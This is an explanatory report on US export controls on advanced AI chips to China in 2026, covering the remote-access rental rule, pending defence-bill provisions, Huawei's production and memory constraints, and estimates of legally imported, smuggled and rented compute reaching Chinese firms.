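The limit is about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its highest result at any bit length, which for the GB300 is about 60,000, at 4 bits. Two racks of 72 GB300s stay under the limit, but three exceed it. At the late-November price, a Chinese company could rent 758 H100s for a year for about $20 million without triggering the rule.

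Training a frontier model takes far more than 758 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million H100-hours, which would keep that many chips busy for more than five years. But the same chips could run a large model for many users, and BIS gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule.

An operator can't get around the limit by dividing one service among several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which are sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Ten sites with 700 H100s each could stay below the limit only if they were not linked. Keeping sites separate would be a serious obstacle to training, but it would matter less for running models, because a Chinese company could send separate groups of users to unconnected providers.

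The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Under US export law, a change in how someone uses a controlled item can count as a transfer, even if the item never moves. For example, if the chips in an Osaka data centre were bought for Japanese customers, its owner or operator needs a licence before renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. This lets BIS regulate rentals without classifying them as exports. The rule also removes an exemption that foreign companies often use when American parts make up only a small share of a product. According to Morrison Foerster, they can't rely on it if they know about a prohibited end use anywhere in the supply chain.

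Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, don't need a licence because BIS considers them less of a security threat. A Chinese online retailer can keep using large numbers of chips abroad to rank its products, but it needs a licence to train a general-purpose language model on the same chips.

Data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, those without one "face future export restrictions". A cloud company could then be unable to get new Nvidia chips for any of its customers, which would be worse for a growing company than losing its Chinese business.

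### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final users are. BIS says that chips sold in these countries have a higher than normal risk of being diverted elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

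Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter reports the shipments. They still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers, because a separate control covers those sales. The table applies the two rules of 2026 to typical cases. "Before" describes what BIS enforced and leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
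|---|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to a Chinese company in Shenzhen | Licence, case by case | No change |
| B200s to the same company | Licence, presumption of denial | No change |
| H200s to its subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence, presumption of denial | No change |
| B200s to a Malaysian cloud company with only local customers | No licence | Licence |
| B200s to Microsoft in Malaysia, with no large Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but the exporter reports the shipment |
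| A French cloud company renting 500 H100s to a Chinese developer | No licence | No licence |
| The same company renting out 1,000 H100s to that developer | No licence | Licence, case by case |

The rule gives American hyperscalers an advantage in South-East Asia. A Malaysian neocloud has to wait for a licence to buy B300s, while Microsoft can install the same chips nearby and rent them to the same customers. Lenders will also notice that a neocloud without a licence can't promise when it will have chips to rent. If local firms order fewer chips, some will probably go to the United States or to American companies' data centres in the region.

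BIS presumes that it will refuse to let Chinese developers buy B300s, but it will consider each application to rent large numbers of B300s to them abroad. Renting is therefore still the easier legal way, on paper, for these developers to get the newest chips. Whether it is easier in practice depends on how many licences BIS grants, and none of the 2026 rules requires it to grant a particular number.

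The rule also tightens the 2025 requirements for chip factories. Designers in countries that need a licence now have fewer ways to show that their chips aren't controlled, so a start-up in Singapore that wants TSMC to make an advanced processor may need American approval, even if it has no connection with China.

### Industry's objections and the government's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rental control a logical extension of existing ones. If a Chinese company needs a licence to own 1,000 H100s, it makes little sense to let it rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without one. The stated concern is that advanced models could help a foreign military or intelligence service develop weapons, spy on computer networks or disrupt them. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also says that the Treasury and the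 National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a regulation that BIS has to enforce.

The argument about consistency is strong, because a model is the same whoever owns the chips that trained it. But renting has one security advantage over selling, because a data centre can cut off a customer, while US officials can't switch off an H200 in Shenzhen. A government that cared mainly about keeping that control might prefer Chinese companies to rent.

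Companies mostly complain that they may not be able to comply. A data centre operator has to find out who directly or indirectly owns its customers, including any it doesn't deal with itself. For example, it might rent 2,000 chips to a Japanese reseller that has a dozen Chinese clients. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so the operator can't protect itself by not asking. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That would make it easier to stay within the limit, but chips would sit idle whenever demand on one side was low.

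How to count computing power towards the 12 million TPP limit is also open to dispute, because BIS's introduction refers in one place to compute for "companies" and in another to compute for "an entity". If the limit applies to all Chinese customers together, two of them with 400 H100s each would put a data centre over it. If it applies to each customer separately, one data centre could serve dozens of customers that size. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for industry to comment on.

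The exemption for recommender systems will be hard to police. From outside the data centre, training a large recommender looks much like training a chatbot. An operator would have to rely on the customer's description or monitor the work closely, which many customers would refuse.

The most serious legal objection to the rule concerns earlier data centre projects that Chinese companies used remotely. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these projects. Many operators signed contracts for them when BIS had stated in published opinions that remote computing was not an export. If BIS now treats some of the projects as violations, these operators could face penalties for deals they had reason to think were legal.

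BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, which the Export Control Reform Act allows. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, four weeks before operators must have licences for existing services. Even if BIS accepts some of the objections, it may not have time to amend the rule before then. There is a case for moving quickly, since a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign new contracts, but this doesn't explain why BIS gave operators with existing customers only 90 days.

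Governments in the region may also object. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the consequences could include import restrictions and less favourable treatment under export controls. This gives Malaysia a reason to police its data centres, although the new licence requirement applies to Malaysian companies and exempts American companies operating there.

### The defence bill and other pending legislation

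The controls described so far are regulations, which the administration can change without Congress, as it did for the H200. Congress is now trying to write some of them into law through the annual defence bill. The bill sets military policy, but members attach other measures to it because it nearly always passes.

The text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that it includes three export control bills.

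The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. An earlier version gave Congress 30 days to block a licence, much as it can with large arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips, to make smuggling harder. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Lawmakers have softened the bill, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies can currently sell to China.

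The ban on Blackwell would change little at first, because license applications for the B200 are already subject to a presumption of denial. It would mainly stop the president from relaxing that policy the way he relaxed it for the H200. If he signed the bill at the end of December, the 18-month ban would last until mid-2028. By then Blackwell will probably be at least one generation old, so the ban would cover most of the period when the chips are most valuable. The H200 is slower than Blackwell and seems to fall outside the ban.

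According to McGuire, the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS has just imposed this requirement on its own authority. A law would make it harder for BIS to withdraw the requirement after hearing from industry, or for a court to find that BIS had exceeded its powers.

The chip industry has fought such measures before. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. BIS then put a similar idea into the January 2026 rule, but as a certificate that BIS evaluates. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) describes another campaign in September 2026, in which Nvidia and AMD asked the White House to remove or soften the new provisions.

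China's government has opposed the three measures from the start. In July, when lawmakers moved to put them into the bill, it denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls in September, while he was meeting Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

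Support for three export-control bills grew quickly after a hearing on 3 December, when senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company had knowingly helped chips reach China. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, took part in smuggling, which Megaspeed denies. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the bills shortly before the hearing, which removed an important obstacle because his committee is responsible for export controls. *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

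As of 9 December, the House had not voted on the bill but could do so that week. The Senate would then have to pass the same text and Trump would have to sign it. Vetoing a 4,000-page defence bill over three provisions would be politically damaging, so the industry's best chance to change those provisions was probably before the text was published.

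## Can China make enough AI chips of its own?

China's chip industry is still far from replacing the chips that export controls keep out. Huawei, a telecoms company and China's largest AI chip designer, accounts for roughly 80% of the AI compute the country produces. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. In total rated speed, Huawei's chips would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would reach only 6%.

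### How volume and speed combine

The average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has a rated speed of 3.9 H100e, and the average Huawei chip 0.59. Nvidia also makes about 3.9 times as many chips, and the two advantages multiply:

$$\frac{5.9}{1.5} \times \frac{3.9}{0.59} \approx 3.9 \times 6.6 \approx 26$$

If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, it would produce only about 15% as much compute. If its chips were as fast as Nvidia's but it made no more of them, it would produce about 25% as much.

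Epoch AI based its estimate on the memory available for each type of chip. The last column of the table shows the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, about 0.5 H100e for the 950 series and 0.76 for the 910C.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled in 2024 | 330,000 |
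| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Half of these chips have no HBM, and only 16% have HBM made in China. The total is more reliable than the breakdown by chip type, because the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The 950DT figure is the most doubtful part of the breakdown. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) puts the chip's volume supply at the end of 2026 or early 2027, so some of the 320,000 may arrive late.

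### Memory is the tightest limit

Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the US controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of that stockpile in 2026. After that, apart from smuggled memory, Huawei will depend on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

CXMT makes a lot of ordinary DRAM, but it has only begun to make HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and will reach 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so much of each year's increase only reaches Huawei the following year.

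Huawei has partly worked around the HBM shortage by selling the 950PR for prefill and keeping its HBM for the 950DT, which has the same processor but 2.5 times the memory bandwidth. Prefill is the stage when a model processes the whole prompt before generating an answer. The chip processes many tokens each time it reads the model's parameters during this stage, so slow memory delays it less.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that Chinese factories could make the processors for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and for running AI services at scale, and did not foresee that Huawei would use it in half its output. But their forecast for Chinese HBM was close to that of Epoch AI, which estimated a year later that there would be enough for 240,000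 chips.

News from November doesn't suggest that the shortage is about to end. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). CXMT has reportedly started trial production of HBM3E, the type used in the B300, and could mass-produce it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Huawei has its own HBM design, with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce (TechNode, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, 2026). More connections let each stack move data faster but don't increase the number of stacks Chinese factories can make.

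Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will have 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026. The Chinese HBM in 240,000 of those 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs. Each 960DT would be twice as fast as a 950DT, but the 80,000 together would provide a third less compute than the 240,000 950DTs. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing an investigation by The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company is allowed to sell to China, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The limited supply of Chinese HBM may be the reason.

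### Transistor density and yield

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's processors. It can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses an older kind of lithography and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can misalign the pattern. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030, because both companies are improving.

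Huawei nevertheless plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, from the 950 to the 960 and then to the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will probably raise transistor density by only 20%, so most of this fourfold gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. With no other improvements, the 970 would need about 3.3 times as much processor silicon as the 950.

Larger dies are harder to make, because a single defect can ruin one. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, the share of working dies (the yield) falls exponentially with area:

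$$\text{yield} = e^{-DA}$$

Here *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI uses the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. The other yields in the table assume the same defect density.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (each of two dies) | 400 | 35% |
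| Ascend 910C (each of two dies) | 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest size a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

This explains why Huawei's new chip is slower than its predecessor by the H100e measure. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which makes large dies far more reliably than SMIC does. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, so it made the dies smaller. In this example, a wafer yields about 3.3 times as many 950s as 910Cs, and together they provide about 2.2 times as much compute.

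SMIC's real yields are secret. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that yields on SMIC's 7-nanometre process are below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Low yields make each working chip more expensive, but they hardly reduce Huawei's output while memory is scarcer than processors.

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China has a lot of experience with packaging, and the export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei says its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of area. But in the example above, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, and only 1% or 2% of stacks made from the largest dies would. Heat is also a much bigger problem in an AI chip, which draws hundreds of watts, than in a phone. Huawei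 doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack logic made with a much denser process.

### From a memory shortage to slow chips

To see which limit matters most, Epoch AI compared Nvidia with a hypothetical Huawei that had only Chinese HBM. It split the gap in their total compute into differences in how much usable memory each company has and how much compute it builds per gigabyte of that memory.

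| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total compute** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

The gap of 200 is much larger than the 26 calculated earlier because this comparison leaves out the 950PR and the chips with foreign memory. In 2026, memory is a far bigger limit than chip speed. By 2028, Epoch AI expects CXMT to have more capacity and better yields, while Nvidia moves to much faster processors, so memory and chip speed matter about equally. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2028, it would still produce only a ninth as much compute. If Chinese memory output keeps growing faster than Nvidia's supply after that, chip speed will become the main limit.

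The forecast for 2028 depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia has not finished. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If each chip had a terabyte, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from the same supply of memory, and the gap in total compute would shrink from about 100-fold to about 25-fold. Huawei could make more chips by putting less memory on each, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

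The gap between individual Nvidia and Huawei chips may grow more slowly than Epoch AI expected. In 4-bit operations, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's Rubin would be 17.5 times as fast as the same Huawei chip in 2027. But Huawei has since moved the launch of the 960DT forward to early 2027 (Thompson (2026), in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*). Rubin would be about nine times as fast as that chip. The number of customers who benefit depends on how many 960DTs Huawei can get memory for.

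### What Huawei's chips cost to buy and run

Huawei's chips compare much better with Nvidia's on price than on speed. Neither company publishes prices for these chips, so Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75× |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2× |
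| Speed per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4× |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |

When bandwidth is the limit, as it often is when a model generates answers, a dollar buys about the same output on paper from either company. In training and prefill, a dollar spent on Nvidia chips buys more than three times as much.

The actual price may be lower than $20,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values an order for 160,000 chips at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. At that price, the 950DT would provide 25% more bandwidth per dollar than the B300, and the gap in speed per dollar would narrow to 2.7 times. But the cost of memory could push the price up. According to a Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan, a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China in November, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000,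 as much as the whole chip does in this order.

Nvidia's software also makes fuller use of its chips than Huawei's does. Developers have used Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, since 2007, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much younger and has a reputation for crashes and poor documentation. Huawei often sends engineers to help large customers adapt their code. The shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to improve CANN, so the software gap could close faster than the manufacturing gap.

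Huawei also tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. A full SuperPoD has about 4,100 H100e of computing power, equal to 23 racks of GB300s. But data traveling between distant chips in a SuperPoD has to cross several shared links, while any two chips in the Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed. The SuperPoD's design suits models made of many small "expert" networks, which can be spread over many chips. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well it handles other work.

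### Horinger and Ulanqab

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses these chips. It has computing power equal to that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Amazon's New Carlisle site had about eight times as much computing power at the start of 2026.

The dates for Horinger's construction come from satellite images. A building counts as operational when it looks complete and the images show its cooling-tower fans moving. The first building was operating by June 2025, and two more followed in May and August 2026. A fourth will probably bring the site to 104,000 H100e in December. The next isn't due until early 2028, when Horinger should reach 141,000.

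Horinger's computers use 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while a B300 needs roughly 1 kilowatt, even including cooling. Horinger also cost more, at about $79,000 per H100e, while the B300 installation in the earlier worked example cost about $31,000, not counting the building. Horinger's figures are for Huawei's older 910B and 910C chips, but Epoch AI's projections suggest that the building with 950DTs will use even more power per H100e.

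DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans a larger site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. It would have at least 160,000 950DTs, or about 81,000 H100e, which is almost exactly as much computing power as Horinger has now. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models and has no current plans to train on them. At the power per chip that Epoch AI projects for Horinger, 160,000 chips would need about 280 megawatts, so a gigawatt site could power several times as many.

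Huawei may take more than a year to deliver DeepSeek's order, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), because shortages of memory and other parts limit this year's production of the 950DT chip to a few hundred thousand. The order alone equals half of the 320,000 chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026.

### Other designers and state support

Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon also design AI chips. Huxiu's *阿里腾讯百度齐交底，国产AI芯片不藏了* (2026) reports that in early 2027 Alibaba will begin mass production of a chip three times as fast as its current one, with another to follow in 2028. Alibaba expects most of its new AI chips in both years to be its own designs. Baidu plans its next chip for 2027. Chinese chips' share of purchasing budgets has already risen from 30% to 46%.

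These companies will add less to China's total than their plans suggest, because they need the same scarce wafers, packaging and memory as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the others grow. Alibaba's forecast implies that chips will stay scarce for another year. It expects its cloud business to grow by 30% to 45% in 2027, held back partly by export controls and uncertain supply, and by more than 50% in 2028, once Chinese chips arrive in volume.

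Analysts expect Huawei and Cambricon to gain the most from Nvidia's retreat (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). One forecast is that Chinese chips will supply 90% of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). A share that high could result from low Nvidia sales as well as high Chinese output, especially since Beijing discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

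The Chinese state supports nearly every stage of production. The third round of its national chip fund, which began in 2024, put $2 billion into CXMT. Substantial state support helps SMIC bear the cost of low yields. SiCarrier, an equipment maker set up by Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion, though Patel and colleagues don't say how much of that came from the state. More funding can pay for more factories, but Chinese chipmakers still can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines because ASML isn't allowed to sell them to China.

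Local governments also subsidise electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. The subsidy offsets some of the cost of running less efficient hardware, but it is small next to the price of the chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, Horinger's computers would use about $120 million of electricity a year. Halving that would save $60 million a year, or about 5% of the site's annual capital cost if that cost is spread over five years.

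### The more optimistic forecasts

The consultancy Futurum expects China to have enough advanced chips by 2028. Its essay *Escape Velocity* (2026) assumes that SMIC will make 5-nanometre chips with good yields by late 2027 and that CXMT will produce HBM4 by 2028. Futurum also cites China's ample electricity supply and Huawei's AI chip revenue, which rose 14-fold in nine quarters to $4.7 billion at the end of 2025.

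That revenue is weak evidence of what China can make alone, because Huawei earned much of it from chips with TSMC processors and Korean memory. The memory schedule also looks too early. Futurum wrote in May that CXMT was shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, but reports from later in the year describe only trial production.

Futurum and Epoch AI agree more about the technology than their conclusions suggest. Epoch AI also expects SMIC to reach roughly 5-nanometre-class processes, and it infers from Huawei's plans that Huawei expects to have memory almost as good as HBM4 by late 2028. But Epoch AI expects China to produce much less of both than Futurum does, and it compares Huawei with Nvidia's current output. Futurum instead asks when further American controls would stop limiting Chinese AI, and it thinks China can reach that point with chips a generation behind.

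王 (2026), an analyst at the Chinese brokerage BOCOM International, assumes in *2027年AI增长能见度上升 AI智能体进一步推动CPU／存储需求* that Chinese designers will ship 5 million AI chips in 2027, with help from more advanced factories and better domestic memory. That would be about 14% of the 34.5 million he forecasts worldwide. But if each chip had 0.5 to 1 H100e, they would provide only 2.5 to 5 million H100e in total, while the 16 million chips he expects from Nvidia would provide over 60 million even if they were no faster than this year's. Most of the Chinese chips would probably need slower memory or foreign HBM, since CXMT's HBM capacity is forecast to grow from 30,000 to only 55,000 wafers a month during 2027.

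Epoch AI also tested a very favourable case for 2030, in which Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month (some analysts expect only 1.4 million) and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. This would be 14 to 20 times its own output in 2026 and more than half of Nvidia's output in 2026, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. With that much new compute each year, Chinese companies could run AI services on a very large scale, even if American developers still had several times as much for training.

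## How much foreign computing power reaches Chinese firms?

Foreign chips provide about two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies can use, despite four years of American export controls. The best breakdown by source is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. It covers chips sold up to roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
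|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

The total is about 14% of the world's 20 million H100e. It is higher than the 10% share given earlier mostly because it includes rented chips in other countries.

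A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging because the two authors compared results only after finishing, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude. A reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100e if the official meant 16-bit operations, or half as much if the official meant 8-bit operations.

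### Legal sales before the H200

Chinese companies bought nearly 200,000 A100s before the first controls in October 2022. Over the next year they bought about 240,000 of the modified chips that Nvidia designed to comply with those controls. They later bought about 1.5 million H20s for almost $18 billion before the United States began requiring a licence in April 2025.

Those H20s add up to only about 220,000 H100e, but they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s, so they added much more to China's compute for running models than the table suggests.

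Washington agreed to resume H20 sales in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports, and sales did not recover.

### How many H200s China has received

The US government also approved about ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

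AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the fullest account of Beijing's limits. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips to train models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, while about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

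| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| American allowance for ByteDance and Tencent | Up to 100,000 each |
| Beijing's expected total approvals | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion, or roughly 80,000–100,000 chips |
| Received on the mainland by early November | About 10,000 each for several companies |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |

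The sales figure comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Dividing it by an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip gives the estimated number of chips.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the third. At those prices, 600,000 H200s would cost $15 billion to $18 billion, six or seven times the revenue Nvidia reported. Earlier sales can't explain the difference, because Kessler's statement in July covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Later sales probably can't either, since Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping these chips and had left them out of its forecast. Perhaps Nvidia recorded some of the sales under other countries, or Reuters' two sources overestimated the stock. Nvidia's revenue is the stronger evidence, so around 100,000 chips is a safer assumption for licensed sales than 600,000.

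If the larger figure is right, the 600,000 H200s would add about 30% to the compute inside China at the end of 2025, and would equal two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. By keeping them out, Beijing is giving up compute now to guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market.

Chinese companies have also turned to weaker chips that they can buy without a special licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, about twice what China spent on H20s. These are orders rather than deliveries, and Beijing could restrict the cards as it did the H20 and H200.

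### Two ways to estimate smuggling

The smuggling estimate given earlier comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the median at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would be 18% of the compute in China at the low end of that range and more than half at the high end.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the two estimates here use indirect evidence. One starts with chips that went missing outside China, and the other with chips on sale inside it. Since nearly every smuggled chip has to pass from a legitimate buyer to a new one, the two totals should roughly agree.

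For the diversion estimate, the researchers listed every case they found in indictments and investigative journalism. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Journalists reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites.

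The researchers then discounted the list for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, which makes 191,000 H100e. If 80% of the reporting is accurate and investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is

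$$\frac{191{,}000 \times 0.8}{0.25} \approx 610{,}000$$

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The result depends mostly on the detection rate, which is little more than an educated guess based on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The simplified calculation gives 1.5 million H100e with a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 with a rate of 80%. This spread nearly matches the simulation's 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

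The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 dealers in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops offering restricted chips. Sales per dealer are much less certain, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and more during the months in 2025 when the H20 was unavailable. After an adjustment for buyers who don't use dealers, the median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

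The combined median gives more weight to the diversion estimate, but it is 660,000 rather than closer to 530,000 because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Averaging random draws from them pulls the median up.

### Checks on the smuggling estimate

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. If the servers behind that gap held the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 180,000 H100e, and this one route could account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median. However, some of those servers may have held ordinary processors, and some of the trade may overlap with cases already on the list.

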